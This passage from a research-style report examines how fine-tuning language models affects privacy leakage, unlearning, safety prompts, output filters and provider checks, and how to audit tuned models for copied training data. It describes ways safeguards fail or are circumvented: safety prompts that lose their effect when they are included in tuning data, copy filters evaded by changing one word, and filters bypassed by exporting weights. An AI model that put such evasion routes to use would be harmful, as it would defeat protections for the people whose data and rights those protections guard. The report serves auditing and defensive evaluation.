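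The run with unrelated names rules out the explanation that the model was just repeating addresses from the fine-tuning data. Some of the 50 training pairs in the main test could have contained correct target addresses, but none of the pairs in this run did, and recovery still rose by 15 points.

Li and colleagues found this effect only under narrow conditions. All six models they tested were open models with 0.1 to 4 billion weights. They created the names from the email addresses, so alice.smith@domain.com became "Alice Smith", which made the answers unusually easy to reconstruct. When they paired names with random strings instead, the model lost almost all the pairs during the Wikipedia training, and fine-tuning didn't recover them.

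Recovery of addresses outside Enron's domain also barely improved in a test that used an earlier version of the method. Tuning on genuine pairs raised it to 81%, so someone who already has some real records may be able to recover much more. But that test had no matched model for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from guessing.

### How one person's data affects another's

In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) found that the risk to one person can depend on who else is in the tuning data. They tuned GPT-2 XL on Wikipedia passages into which they had inserted Enron email addresses, each only once. At regular intervals during training, they prompted the model with 25,000 random snippets of web text and searched its output for the inserted addresses.

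Borkar and colleagues found that a model didn't output some addresses soon after training on them but did later, after training on other people's addresses. They call this assisted memorisation, and it accounted for up to a third of the memorisation they found. Text with similar names seems to trigger it. When they removed such text from the later training data, the model no longer output 167 of 177 addresses.

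Borkar and colleagues count a hit whenever the output contains an address from the data, so some hits may be chance combinations of familiar names. They expect the effect to extend to pretraining data, but this experiment doesn't test that because the addresses came from earlier in the same tuning run.

Adding people to the data made the addresses of those already in it easier to extract. Borkar and colleagues tuned ten models on growing shares of the addresses, from 10% to 100%. They extracted 283 addresses from the model tuned on all the addresses and 57 from the model tuned on half. Extraction of the first 10% of addresses rose by a factor of up to about 7.5, although the data about those people hadn't changed.

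Removing some people's data could also expose other people's. Borkar and colleagues deleted every address they had extracted from the training data and tuned the base model again, and the new model revealed different ones. It took four rounds before the same prompts yielded nothing. Models retrained without any deletions revealed fewer new addresses, so random variation in training doesn't fully explain the result. The original model had assigned a fairly high probability to most of the newly exposed addresses. A company that deletes one customer's data and retrains should therefore test the new model for leaks of other people's data.

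### Can fine-tuning bring back unlearned information?

Machine unlearning adjusts an existing model so that it stops producing particular information, which is cheaper than retraining for every deletion request. But later fine-tuning can undo it. According to *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), Hu and colleagues (not the team behind LoRA) showed that a small amount of harmless, loosely related text can restore what a model had unlearned. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes a model that unlearned business knowledge and regained it after fine-tuning on other subjects, such as chemistry.

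One explanation is that unlearning often makes an answer less likely without removing the information behind it, much as safety training does with harmful answers. Training on related text can then make the old answer likely again. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* develops this explanation mathematically, but only for information the model learned during fine-tuning.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* finds that similar sentence structure matters more than a shared topic in making a model relearn unlearned data. Training on text with the same structure as the unlearned data changes the weights in much the same way as training on that data again. If this also holds for contact details, fine-tuning on a customer's ordinary address list could be riskier than fine-tuning on an article about the people whose details the model unlearned.

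Li and colleagues found no such recovery. They applied negative preference optimisation, an unlearning method that trains a model away from chosen answers, to GPT-2 Medium at two strengths. Afterwards, one version could still give 71% of the target addresses and the other 32%, and further tuning barely changed either figure. But they tested only one unlearning method on one model, and the tuning data came from the unlearned model itself. Text from another source might have recovered more addresses, so this isn't good evidence that unlearned data are safe from later tuning.

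### Personal data in the customer's own file

A tuned model can also memorise personal data that the customer supplies. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, tested how this depends on repetition. They added 800 test email addresses and phone numbers to a tuning set of 75,000 examples. Each address or number appeared between 1 and 50 times. After three epochs of LoRA training, they gave each model the text that came before an address or number and checked whether the model produced it.

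| Model | 1 copy | 2 copies | 5 copies | 10 copies | 20 copies | 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0% | 0.2% | 16.4% | 64.4% | 94.7% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.8% | 9.1% | 46.9% | 88.1% | 94.0% | 100% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.1% | 7.7% | 61.7% |
| VaultGemma-1B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6.3% | 45.8% |

The low rates for single copies suggest that the models couldn't guess the answers from the prompts. The first test used different records at each level of repetition, but a second test used the same 50 throughout. In Gemma-2-2B, the extraction rate for these records rose from zero with one copy to 36% with five and 90% with ten.

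No number of copies is safe, because extraction also depends on the training settings. When Noor and colleagues chose each model's settings for its performance on the customer's task, extraction from Gemma-3-1B averaged 29.8% for records that appeared once and 93.6% for those with ten copies. For VaultGemma-1B, the figures were 4.4% and 95.8%. Google pretrained VaultGemma with a method that limits memorisation, but that method protects the pretraining data, not data a customer adds later.

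Differentially private training can also protect the customer's file. It caps the influence of each example on an update to the weights, then adds random noise. When Noor and colleagues used both steps, they extracted nothing in 9,600 attempts. The cap alone was unreliable. For Gemma-3-1B, it raised the extraction rate for records with 50 copies from 61.7% to 83.3%.

Protecting privacy lowered Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy from 78.8% to 47.4% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. These attacks failed, but the formal privacy guarantee covers single examples, so it is much weaker for a detail that appears 50 times.

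Repetition was a weaker predictor in real medical records. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, tuned models to write follow-up plans from 26,306 German hospital discharge summaries. The input text contained names that the models didn't need for their answers. In Llama-3.2-1B, the number of times a name appeared explained only 24% of the variation in how often the researchers could extract it. Names in document headers were among the most frequent, but the model memorised them only at a learning rate about ten times as high.

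These findings are compatible. Noor and colleagues kept most other factors constant and used a task that taught the model to output private details, whereas names in hospital records also differ in context and relevance to the task.

The hospital records were private, so an untuned model was almost certainly guessing when it produced a correct name. Given the preceding text and the name's first letter, Llama-3.1-8B produced 83 correct names before tuning and 48 afterwards. Llama-3.2-1B's count rose from 25 to 91, but the number of different names was 15 both times. Across the models with 8 to 12 billion weights, tuning didn't consistently increase the count.

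A better baseline is a model tuned on similar records that don't include the people in question. *TRAP* (2026) splits the data in half and tunes a separate model on each half, so each model is the baseline for the other.

### How far this applies to large production models

GPT-3.5 Turbo is the only large production model in these studies, and it is now old. The others have at most 13 billion weights, and in most of the experiments the researchers taught the models the personal data shortly before testing them. A production model may have seen a person's address once among trillions of tokens, so the address could be much harder to recover. But larger GPT-2 models generally leaked more in the tests by Chen and colleagues, and fine-tuning has made ChatGPT reproduce memorised news articles.

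Outsiders can't easily tell whether fine-tuning exposes personal data because they don't know whose details a provider trained on. The provider could fine-tune its model on a few names and addresses, then compare the model's answers about people in the original training data with its answers about similar people who weren't in it.

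## Do system prompts, output filters and provider checks still work on a tuned model?

System prompts, output filters and provider checks are separate from the model's weights, so a customer's fine-tuning doesn't remove them, even when it weakens refusals or makes memorised text easier to extract. However, a tuned model may respond differently to the same system prompt, and it may produce a kind of text that the filter has rarely processed before.

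### Safety prompts after fine-tuning

*Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (Lyu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found that putting a safety prompt in every training example makes the prompt less effective. A safety prompt is a system prompt like the one Meta recommended when it released Llama 2-Chat, which tells the model to be helpful, respectful and honest while staying safe. Customers are likely to include such a prompt in their training data because they usually train a model in the same format in which they will use it.

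They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on GSM8K's school mathematics problems, either with Meta's safety prompt in every example or without it, and then tested each tuned model with and without the prompt. The test had 400 direct harmful requests from four categories in which tuned models had often failed. GPT-4 scored the answers, and the table gives the share of answers that received the highest harm score, averaged over three seeds for the tuned models.

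| Model | Harmful answers, no safety prompt in use | Harmful answers, safety prompt in use | Maths score, safety prompt in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not tuned | 2.8% | 0.0% | 6.5% |
| Tuned without the safety prompt | 11.0% | 1.1% | 30.0% |
| Tuned with the safety prompt | 6.8% | 18.1% | 33.5% |

When a customer trained a model without the safety prompt and added it afterwards, the rate of harmful answers stayed close to 1%. When the customer used the prompt both during and after training, the rate was 18.1%, higher than the 11.0% with no safety prompt at either stage.

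Lyu and colleagues say they don't fully understand why. One plausible explanation is that the training data pair the safety prompt with thousands of ordinary answers and no refusals, so the model learns to treat it as the usual opening of a maths exercise. In experiments by Wang, Hu and colleagues, a model also seemed to learn to ignore alarming keywords that always appeared in the same place, as a safety prompt does. Using a differently worded safety prompt after training didn't solve the problem.

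The result for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they tuned on GSM8K through OpenAI's service, is even clearer. When tested with the safety prompt, the original model gave harmful answers to 0.75% of the requests, the version tuned without the prompt to 4.5%, and the version tuned with it to 27.0%. The original model gave harmful answers to 27.25% when tested without the prompt, so tuning with the prompt had removed almost all of the prompt's effect.

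The pattern held on two other datasets, though the size of the effect varied. After training on OpenOrca, a large collection of general instructions, Llama 2 gave 2.5% harmful answers when the prompt was added only afterwards, compared with 21.5% when it was present throughout. On ChatDoctor, which contains medical questions, the figures were 1.5% and 3.75%. Stopping the training early gave a worse balance of safety and maths ability than adding the prompt only afterwards.

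Lyu and colleagues also wrote 100 requests that start like a maths problem and end by asking for a social media post that encourages something dangerous, such as drunk driving. With the safety prompt in use, the untuned Llama 2 complied with none of them. The version tuned without the prompt complied with 5, and the version tuned with it complied with 38. Adding 2,483 refusal examples to the training data cut these numbers to 4 and 12. The refusal examples were short, direct requests, which may be why they didn't fully protect against disguised ones.

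A safety prompt can therefore keep most of its effect on a tuned model if the customer leaves it out of the training data. This only helps honest customers, since anyone who wants harmful answers can train with the prompt or delete it. The models tested are also old. Arditi and colleagues' work on Llama-2 7B gives some independent support. After they removed the model's refusal direction, the default system prompt still prevented most harmful answers.

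Evidence from newer models is less direct. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tests models on requests whose harmful meaning appears only when the model combines pieces of information. A system prompt asking the model to consider the harm of the combined information made all three tested models substantially safer, but its effect on refusals of harmless requests varied by model. The paper doesn't describe these models as customer-tuned, so the result supports using safety prompts in general but doesn't show that they still work after fine-tuning.

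There is even less evidence on whether system prompts stop a tuned model from copying. Liu and colleagues list system prompts among the safeguards that AI companies use against infringing output, but none of their four main experiments gives a tuned model an instruction not to quote. Whether a model followed such an instruction would also depend on weights that fine-tuning has changed.

### Filters that classify text

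Some output filters are classifiers, separate models that estimate how likely a text is to be harmful. The system blocks any text that scores above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks more harmful answers but also more harmless ones. *HyperSafe* (2026) names Llama Guard, WildGuard and Granite Guardian as examples, and notes that such a model can check the user's request, the answer or both.

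Anthropic has published unusually complete figures for one of these systems. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues started from a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, mostly concerning chemical, biological and similar weapons. They used a language model to generate training examples from the list, then trained one classifier to check requests and another to check answers. The second scores an answer as the model writes it, so it can cut the answer off partway.

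They tested the system on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts:

- **Block rate.** The share of jailbreaks that succeeded fell from 86% to 4.4%.
- **False refusals.** Refusals in a sample of real user traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 3,800 per million conversations.
- **Cost.** Running the model took 23.7% more computing power.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had no customer fine-tuning in this test. The classifier's weights would be the same in front of a tuned model, but the outcome also depends on how often the model complies. If h is the model's harmful compliance and c is the share of harmful answers that the filter catches, the share of harmful requests that end in a harmful answer reaching the user is

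$$h_{\text{delivered}} = h\,(1 - c)$$

The classifiers stopped about 95% of the jailbreaks that had worked before. If a filter did equally well on the models that Cao and colleagues tested, it would cut the aligned Llama-3.1-8B's rate of compliance with harmful requests from 0.7% to about 0.04%. The rate for its worst Alpaca-tuned version would fall from 59.0% to about 3%, which is still about four times the aligned model's rate without a filter.

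In practice, c may also fall, because a classifier learns from typical answers and a customer may have trained the model to write in an unusual style or format. A filter also has no effect on harms it was not built to detect. For example, a filter for weapons instructions would probably not stop the bad financial advice or malicious suggestions of an emergently misaligned model.

Anthropic has since made its classifiers need much less computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on real traffic and a 40-fold cut in computation compared with a simpler version of the new design. It achieves this partly by using linear probes that read the main model's own activations, so the filter is no longer fully separate from the model's weights. In Cao and colleagues' tuned models, such probes still worked at the end of the request but were often much weaker just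 before the answer. A provider that reuses a probe on customers' models would therefore need to test it on those models and choose carefully at which point in the text to read the activations.

HyperSafe adds a small network that runs alongside the tuned model, scores each prompt for safety and determines whether the model should answer or refuse. The customer's weights stay unchanged, which avoids harming performance on the task they were tuned for but also means that anyone who holds the weights can run them without the extra network.

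### Filters that match stored text

A classifier can recognise that an answer explains how to make a weapon, but a page of a copyrighted novel looks much like any other page of fiction. To detect copying, a filter has to compare the output with the protected text itself. A simple version works like this:

1. Split every protected text into overlapping runs of n tokens, and store a short numerical code for each run.
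2. While the model writes, calculate the code for its latest n tokens.
3. If that code is in the store, block the answer or make the model choose a different token.

Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues built a filter of this kind in *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2023). They stored every sequence of n tokens from the training data in a Bloom filter, a compact table that matches every stored sequence but occasionally also matches one that isn't stored. Whenever the next token would have completed a stored sequence, the model had to pick another, which prevented every exact copy of n tokens or more.

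The filter still let training data through. A model that can't write the exact next word can choose a near-equivalent and continue copying, and this sometimes happened with prompts that nobody had altered to defeat the filter. When prompts were in a slightly different style, such as capital letters, the model continued in that style, and the filter missed text that a reader would recognize as the same.

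The arithmetic explains why this weakness is so serious. After n − 1 copied words, a single changed word is enough to start the count again, so the share of the original that can pass is

$$\frac{n-1}{n}$$

A filter that blocks runs of ten words copied from a source can pass a text that is 90% identical to it, and one that blocks runs of 50 words can pass a text that is 98% identical. Near-verbatim recall, a strict measure used by Ahmed and colleagues, would still count most of either text as extracted, because it joins matching blocks separated by one or two words.

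The easiest altered copies to catch are those that differ from the original only in capital letters or punctuation. In Liu and colleagues' search of web text, ignoring these differences revealed most of the long passages that exact matching had missed. A filter that matches exact characters would also miss such copies.

Text with a few changed words is harder to catch. A filter can allow some substitutions or require a shorter match, but then it will block more innocent text, because short matches often arise by chance. A filter that requires only a very short match would also block a lawyer quoting a statute or a student quoting a poem.

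Matching also protects only the texts in the store. A provider could index well-known books, but a store of everyone's home and email addresses would itself be a privacy risk. Blocking anything that looks like an email address needs no list, but it also blocks a company's own contact details.

### Google's filter on a tuned Gemini

The best evidence about a copying filter on a tuned model comes from the Gemini-2.5-Pro models that Liu and colleagues fine-tuned to expand plot summaries into prose. Google's filter still ran on these models and detected some of the copied text. The service often returned an empty answer with the stop reason RECITATION, the names of the detected books, and start and end positions. This happened with *Sapiens*, *The Kite Runner*, *Twilight*, *The Hunger Games*, *A Game of Thrones* and many others.

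Plenty of copied text still got past the filter. *Sapiens* is one of the books that triggered it, yet the tuned Gemini produced a 445-word span from that book in a single answer, as well as many shorter copies. Liu and colleagues believe the filter lowered Gemini's scores for some books, but they don't report what share of copied passages it stopped.

Their experiment was a hard test for any filter, because they took 100 outputs for each passage and pooled the results. Let a be the chance that one output copies the passage and b the chance that the filter blocks a copy. The chance that at least one copy gets through in n attempts is

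$$1 - \big(1 - a(1-b)\big)^n$$

If the model copies the passage in 10% of its outputs and the filter blocks 95% of the copies, a single request yields an unblocked copy 0.5% of the time, but 100 requests yield at least one 39% of the time. A filter can therefore work for most single requests and still often let a copy through over 100 attempts. The 39% figure assumes that the filter's misses are independent, but a filter might instead block every copy or none, depending on whether it recognises the passage.

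Nobody outside Google can say why the filter let a 445-word copy through. The filter may have held only part of the book, or it may act on something other than the length of the match. The copies may also have differed slightly from the stored text. Liu and colleagues removed punctuation before matching, so a span they counted as unbroken could have different commas or quotation marks from the printed book.

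They also argue that the filter implies Google keeps copies of these books in the systems that serve the model, as well as in the weights. The filter must compare the output with something, but as the Bloom filter shows, a program can detect a known passage from stored codes without keeping a readable copy. We therefore can't tell from the stops alone what Google stores.

Liu and colleagues describe no similar stops for GPT-4o. Whatever output checks OpenAI was running, its tuned model delivered 394 consecutive words of *Coraline*.

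### What providers check before and after training

A provider that runs the training can also inspect the customer's data and test the finished model, and OpenAI has done both. When it opened fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo in August 2023, OpenAI explained in *GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning and API updates* that it would pass training data through its moderation tool and a second moderation system based on GPT-4. Wang, Zhang and colleagues point out that harmless examples can weaken safety without containing anything a toxicity detector would find, so a screen that checks examples one at a time can still miss a training set that has this effect.

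Testing the tuned model is a more direct check, because it measures the result of training, whatever the data looked like. OpenAI's guide to supervised fine-tuning describes a test in 13 categories, including hate, self-harm, violence and illicit activity. Each category has its own pass mark. If too many answers in any category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which category it failed.

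None of the 13 categories covers the reproduction of copyrighted text, so a model could pass the test and still reproduce novels. The check can also miss the kinds of harmful output it is meant to catch. Fraser and colleagues' training log recorded OpenAI's safety check on their tuned GPT-4o-mini, but the model later answered a hate-speech request with a death threat. The pass mark for each category allows some failures, and a test of this size can't include every kind of request.

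Google's public instructions leave more to the customer. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* includes an optional evaluation after training. The customer chooses the measures, and the guide's worked example scores the tuned model's fluency. The customer can also compare the output with a reference answer or have a model grade it according to the customer's instructions. A customer could use model grading to count harmful answers, but would have to write the test and know to run it. Google may run other checks that the guide doesn't describe.

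OpenAI plans to shut down Evals, the dashboard and programming interface its customers use to test models, on 30 November 2026. It directs users to Promptfoo, another testing tool. Customers can still compare a tuned model with the original by sending both the same requests, but they will have to organise the test outside Evals.

### What customers can tune now

OpenAI is withdrawing fine-tuning as a self-service product in three stages:

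- **7 May 2026.** Organisations that had never run a fine-tuning job could no longer start one.
- **2 July 2026.** The same applied to organisations that hadn't used a tuned model in the previous 60 days.
- **6 January 2027.** The remaining customers lose the ability to start new jobs.

OpenAI said it was shutting down self-serve fine-tuning because fewer customers need it. Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, quotes an email in which the company told developers that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than earlier ones, and that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster". Sawers wrote the article for Tessl, which sells tools for use with coding agents and so has an interest in customers using prompts instead of fine-tuning.

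Existing tuned models keep running until OpenAI retires their base models, which will happen soon for many customers. OpenAI has scheduled the tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano for removal on 23 October 2026. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, their "mini" versions and all models tuned from them are scheduled for removal on 14 January 2027, eight days after the last date for new fine-tuning jobs. Most of the published experiments on OpenAI's service used these models, so outside researchers will soon have little chance to repeat those experiments or to find out whether OpenAI's checks have improved.

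Other providers still offer fine-tuning. Google's guide to tuning Gemini uses Gemini 3.5 Flash in its examples, and Sawers reported in May 2026 that companies could also still tune Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock. Customers send requests for a tuned Gemini model to an endpoint, an address on Google's own machines, so Google can still filter every answer.

Google's arrangement for models with public weights is very different. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* lists versions of Gemma, Qwen, Llama and GLM, including Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.8 27B. Google runs the training and puts the tuned weights in the customer's storage, and the customer can export them and run them anywhere. If the customer runs the model outside Google's machines, an output filter on those machines can't check the text it writes.

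Customers can also start from a model that they or others have already tuned, as long as it has the same architecture as one on the list. The aligned model's safety record is then a poor guide to how safe the starting model is.

Five of the eight models that Cao and colleagues tested are on Google's list, so their results apply to a service that customers can use today. For Qwen3-8B, Google offers only full fine-tuning, which weakened the model's refusals considerably more than LoRA did in Cao and colleagues' tests with instruction-style data. Google's settings may give different results.

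Thinking Machines sells a third kind of service, Tinker, which Liu and colleagues used to tune DeepSeek-V3.1. The customer writes the training code, Thinking Machines runs it on its own hardware, and the customer can download the resulting adapter. People with suitable hardware can also download an open model and tune it themselves.

| Route | Who runs the tuned model | Can the provider's output filter still act? |
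|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's service | OpenAI, until it retires the underlying model | Yes |
| Gemini on Google Cloud | Google | Yes, and Liu and colleagues saw it block some copied text |
| Open model tuned on Google Cloud | Google or anyone the customer chooses | Not once the customer exports the weights |
| Tinker | Thinking Machines or anyone the customer chooses | Not once the customer downloads the adapter and runs it elsewhere |
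| Downloaded weights | The user | No provider is involved |

In the last three rows, whoever runs the model can add a filter, and an honest company has good reason to. Llama Guard and similar classifiers are free to download. A filter against copying is harder to replace, because the company would have to obtain the protected books and articles and build its own index of them.

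## How should a tuned model be tested for reproduction of training data?

A tester can check whether fine-tuning has made a model copy text from its original training by comparing the aligned and tuned models on two sets of texts. One set contains texts that the developer probably trained on, and the other contains similar texts published too late to be included. If copying rises more for the older texts than for the newer ones after tuning, memorisation is a likely reason.

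### Decide in advance what counts as copying

The tester should write down the claim being tested before generating any text, because the claim determines which prompts and filters are suitable. To show that users of a writing tool will sometimes receive long copies of published novels, the tester needs realistic prompts and the same filters that users face. The tester can use prompts that no user would type to show that a model has memorised a particular novel, because that claim is about what the model's weights store.

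Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues recommend fixing the whole procedure before seeing any scores: the model, the sampling settings, the rule for choosing prompts, the score, and the rule for deciding what score is high enough. The usual minimum match is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. A tester can also count shorter matches, but should name the lengths beforehand. Otherwise it is easy to try several lengths and report the most striking result.

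A tester who keeps rewriting prompts until an old text appears must put the same effort into the new texts, because a prompt search can also make a model produce text it never saw in training. One published method searches for a prompt that is shorter than the target text and makes the model produce it, and treats success as a sign of memorisation. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues used it to make Llama 2 13B produce a famous quotation from the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky. They then used it to make the model produce a sentence that the basketball player Jalen Brunson said in 2026, long after the model was trained.

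### Choose the old and new texts

The two sets should be as alike as possible in author, genre, format and length. For example, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues paired Dan Brown's *The Da Vinci Code* with his 2025 novel *The Secret of Secrets*. They found that 68.5% of the older book lay in passages to which Llama 3.1 70B assigned a higher probability than to any original passage in the new one. Joseph Finder's *Killer Instinct* was also in the training data, but it scored about the same as his 2025 novel, so a book can be in the training data without the model having memorised a measurable amount of it.

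The comparison texts should also be about as well known as the texts being tested, which is difficult to arrange. Ma and colleagues tuned the aligned Llama 3.1 70B to continue passages from 43 books, then tested it on others. Before tuning, none of its continuations of nine test books closely matched the original. After tuning on 500 examples, its continuations of five well-known books were much closer to the originals, and those of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* scored about 0.9 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. Two books that Project Gutenberg had added after the training cutoff showed no improvement.

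A tester would expect this pattern if tuning had released memorised text. But two obscure older books didn't improve either. In the full set of 32 books, four of the five late additions had fewer than ten ratings on Goodreads, while more than half of the older books had around 10,000 or more. The comparison therefore can't fully separate the effects of a book's age and its popularity.

Poor matching makes the test overstate memorisation if the new texts are harder to predict for reasons unrelated to training, and understate it if they contain old material. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues found older text in 12 of their 5,000 new Wikipedia passages. At their strictest setting, removing those 12 raised the estimated memorisation rate for the older passages from 0.44% to 3.06%.

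The tester also has to search the customer's tuning file for the target texts, ignoring differences in case and punctuation, and drop any target that appears there. Otherwise the tuned model might be repeating the customer's own data.

### Run both models in the same way

A test should use the same prompts, sampling settings and number of samples for the aligned and tuned models. Testing both on the same passages makes the comparison more precise, because only passages on which the models differ affect the result. When Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues compared two sizes of the open model OLMo 2 in this way, they could detect a difference of less than one percentage point in the share of 5,000 passages that each had memorised.

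Before running the test, the tester should check the prompts for wording from the target texts. Removing exact phrases isn't enough, because names and events can also reveal the wording. If a language model writes the summaries, it may have memorised the older texts and include more of their wording. The tester should therefore measure how much of the target's vocabulary the prompts contain, separately for older and newer texts, and rewrite the prompts if those for the older texts contain more.

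Testing with the provider's output filter on measures what a user would receive, while testing with it off measures what the model writes. A customer who can't switch the filter off should count blocked answers separately, because counting them as free of copied text would make the model look safer than it is.

The results should include the longest span in any single output, the number of spans above the chosen length, the coverage (the share of the source text that the pooled outputs match), and the cost. Cooper estimated a cost of about $11,500 for one model, from roughly 810 million tokens of output plus the prompts. A test of 40 books of 100,000 tokens each, with 100 samples per passage from both an aligned and a tuned model, would produce about 800 million tokens and cost a similar amount at the same prices. Testing 20 passages per book instead of about 250 would cut the cost by more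 than 90%, but would measure coverage only for those passages.

### An invented audit

Suppose a company tunes a hosted model on its own short stories, then tests both the aligned model and the tuned one on 20 older novels and 20 new ones by the same authors. The figures here are invented.

| Average coverage | Aligned model | Tuned model | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older novels | 7% | 40% | 33 points |
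| New novels | 5% | 18% | 13 points |

The model can't have memorised the new novels, so their 13-point rise must have another cause. Tuning on fiction may have made the model's prose more like a novel, for example, or made it follow the summaries more closely. If these effects are equally strong for the older novels, the rise left to explain is

$$(40 - 7) - (18 - 5) = 20 \text{ percentage points}$$

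Economists call this calculation difference-in-differences. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) used it in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* to measure what language models memorise during pretraining. They measured how much better a model predicted passages after training on them, then subtracted its improvement over the same period on passages it hadn't trained on. In the invented audit, comparing only the two final scores would give 22 points, because it would include the two-point gap that existed before tuning.

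The method depends on an assumption called parallel trends. In this audit, it means that coverage of the older novels would have risen by 13 points too if the model had memorised none of them. Several things could make that false:

- The older novels may contain more of the phrases that are common in fiction generally, perhaps because other writers have imitated them. Tuning would then raise their coverage more even without memorisation, and 20 points would be too high.
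- The company's stories may resemble the older novels more than the new ones, with the same effect.
- A new novel in a series may repeat phrases from earlier books. This would raise the control's score and make 20 points too low.
- The provider's filter may recognise the older novels but not the new ones, which would also make the figure too low.

The result also depends on whether style and prompts multiply coverage or add a fixed number of points to it. Coverage of the new novels rose to 3.6 times its original level. If the effect is to multiply coverage, the older novels would have reached about 25% without memorisation, leaving 15 points unexplained instead of 20. The test can't show which assumption is right.

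Chance also affects the difference between the two groups. Passages from one novel aren't independent, so the sample size is closer to 20 novels per group than to thousands of passages. If the rise varied between novels with a standard deviation of 20 points in the older group and 8 in the new one, a 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 10 to 30 points. That interval would not account for variation from tuning the model again with a different random seed.

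Long copied spans could identify which words the model had memorised, which even an exact figure of 20 points wouldn't do. If the tuned model wrote 210 consecutive words of an older novel, that would be strong evidence of memorisation, whatever the right correction for coverage, provided that the aligned model never copied more than 16 consecutive words and neither model copied more than 17 from a new novel.

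### What it means to find no copies

If a tester takes 100 samples and finds no copy, the model could still produce one later. The highest probability per sample that remains plausible is

$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - (1 - c)^{1/n}$$

where n is the number of independent samples and c is the level of confidence. With 100 samples and 95% confidence, this gives 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or about 3%. If the true probability were higher than that, 100 samples would have contained at least one copy more than 95% of the time. Ten samples without a copy leave an upper bound of 26%, and 1,000 leave 0.3%.

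An upper bound of 3% on the copying rate may be too weak for a busy service. A model that copies a passage in 1% of its answers has a 37% chance of producing no copies in 100 samples. Over 10,000 similar requests, it would produce about 100.

The bound applies only to the one prompt, settings and filters tested. At temperature zero, 100 runs may all give the same answer and so count as only one test. Pooling results across passages can hide a passage with a much higher rate than the average. If 300 passages yield no copies in 100 samples each, the upper bound on their average rate is about 0.01%, but one of them could still have a rate of 2%. A passage with that rate has a 13% chance of yielding no copies in 100 samples.

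Finding no copies also doesn't show that the text is absent from the weights.

### Planting test records in the tuning data

Customers control their own tuning file, even if they can't be sure which older texts the provider trained on. They can add canaries, which are invented records that exist nowhere else, and check whether the tuned model reproduces them. For example, a made-up name and phone number can stand in for a real person's record without putting anyone's details at risk.

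A canary test needs a control group too. In their study of repeated email addresses and phone numbers, Noor and colleagues made 1,000 reference records in the same way as the planted ones and left them out of training. They checked that the records in both groups had similar lengths and a similar mix of emails and phone numbers. They also chose the training settings by how well the model did its normal tasks, before looking at any privacy results, so they couldn't favour settings that happened to leak less.

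One measure of memorisation is the difference in loss between the two groups:

$$\text{gap} = \text{mean loss on reference records} - \text{mean loss on planted records}$$

A positive gap means the model predicts the planted records better. This is evidence that training on them affected the model, but it doesn't show that a user could extract them. Noor and colleagues therefore tested extraction separately, and found that a strong memorisation score didn't reliably predict which individual records the model would reveal.

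The customer should plant records at the same levels of repetition as the real data, since repetition usually makes a record easier to extract. If a model reveals none of 200 planted records, the formula for null results gives a 95% upper bound of about 1.5% on the share of similar records that it would reveal under the same attack.

### Known training data and token probabilities

A few developers publish their models' training data, as with OLMo 2 and Pythia, so a tester can check whether a text was included. The tester can tune one of these models on the customer's file and run the planned test on it first. If the test can't distinguish texts that were in the training data from matched texts that weren't, even when copying is well above zero, it isn't ready for a model whose training data are secret. However, a tester can learn little from a good result on OLMo 2 about how much a different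 model has memorised.

A tester with access to token probabilities can calculate the exact chance that a model will copy a passage by running the model over it once, without sampling. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to 200 books and 14 models. The researchers started a new passage every ten characters, which gave about 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*. For each passage, they calculated the chance that a model given the first 50 tokens would write the next 50 exactly.

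They counted a passage as extracted if that chance was at least 0.1%. To check for false positives, they ran the same procedure on books published in 2025. In one of these, a novel of about 62,000 passages, only the standard copyright notice and popular quotations came close to 0.1%. The highest chance for any other passage was about one in ten quadrillion. They also ran the procedure on an older book with Phi 4, a model that hadn't trained on whole copyrighted books. Phi 4 reproduced only widely quoted text, such as verses from the King James Bible.

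Comparing these probabilities before and after tuning would be much more informative than comparing samples. If tuning raised a passage's probability from one in a quadrillion to one in a million, the calculation would show that the passage had become a billion times as likely, while a hundred samples from each model would almost certainly not contain it.

Results for individual books are more useful than an average. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of random passages from a large collection of books, but almost all of George Orwell's *1984*. A tuned model could likewise have a low average while reproducing long passages from one book.

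Token probabilities describe the model rather than the whole service, because output filters don't act on them. Calculating them for this test also requires a fixed prompt and a fixed target, so the method suits prefix continuation better than open-ended requests. A chat model should receive the prompt in the format its users will use.

### Predicting memorisation before tuning

Canaries measure leakage after a training run. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith, 2026) showed that the passages a model will memorise from a tuning file can often be predicted before tuning begins.

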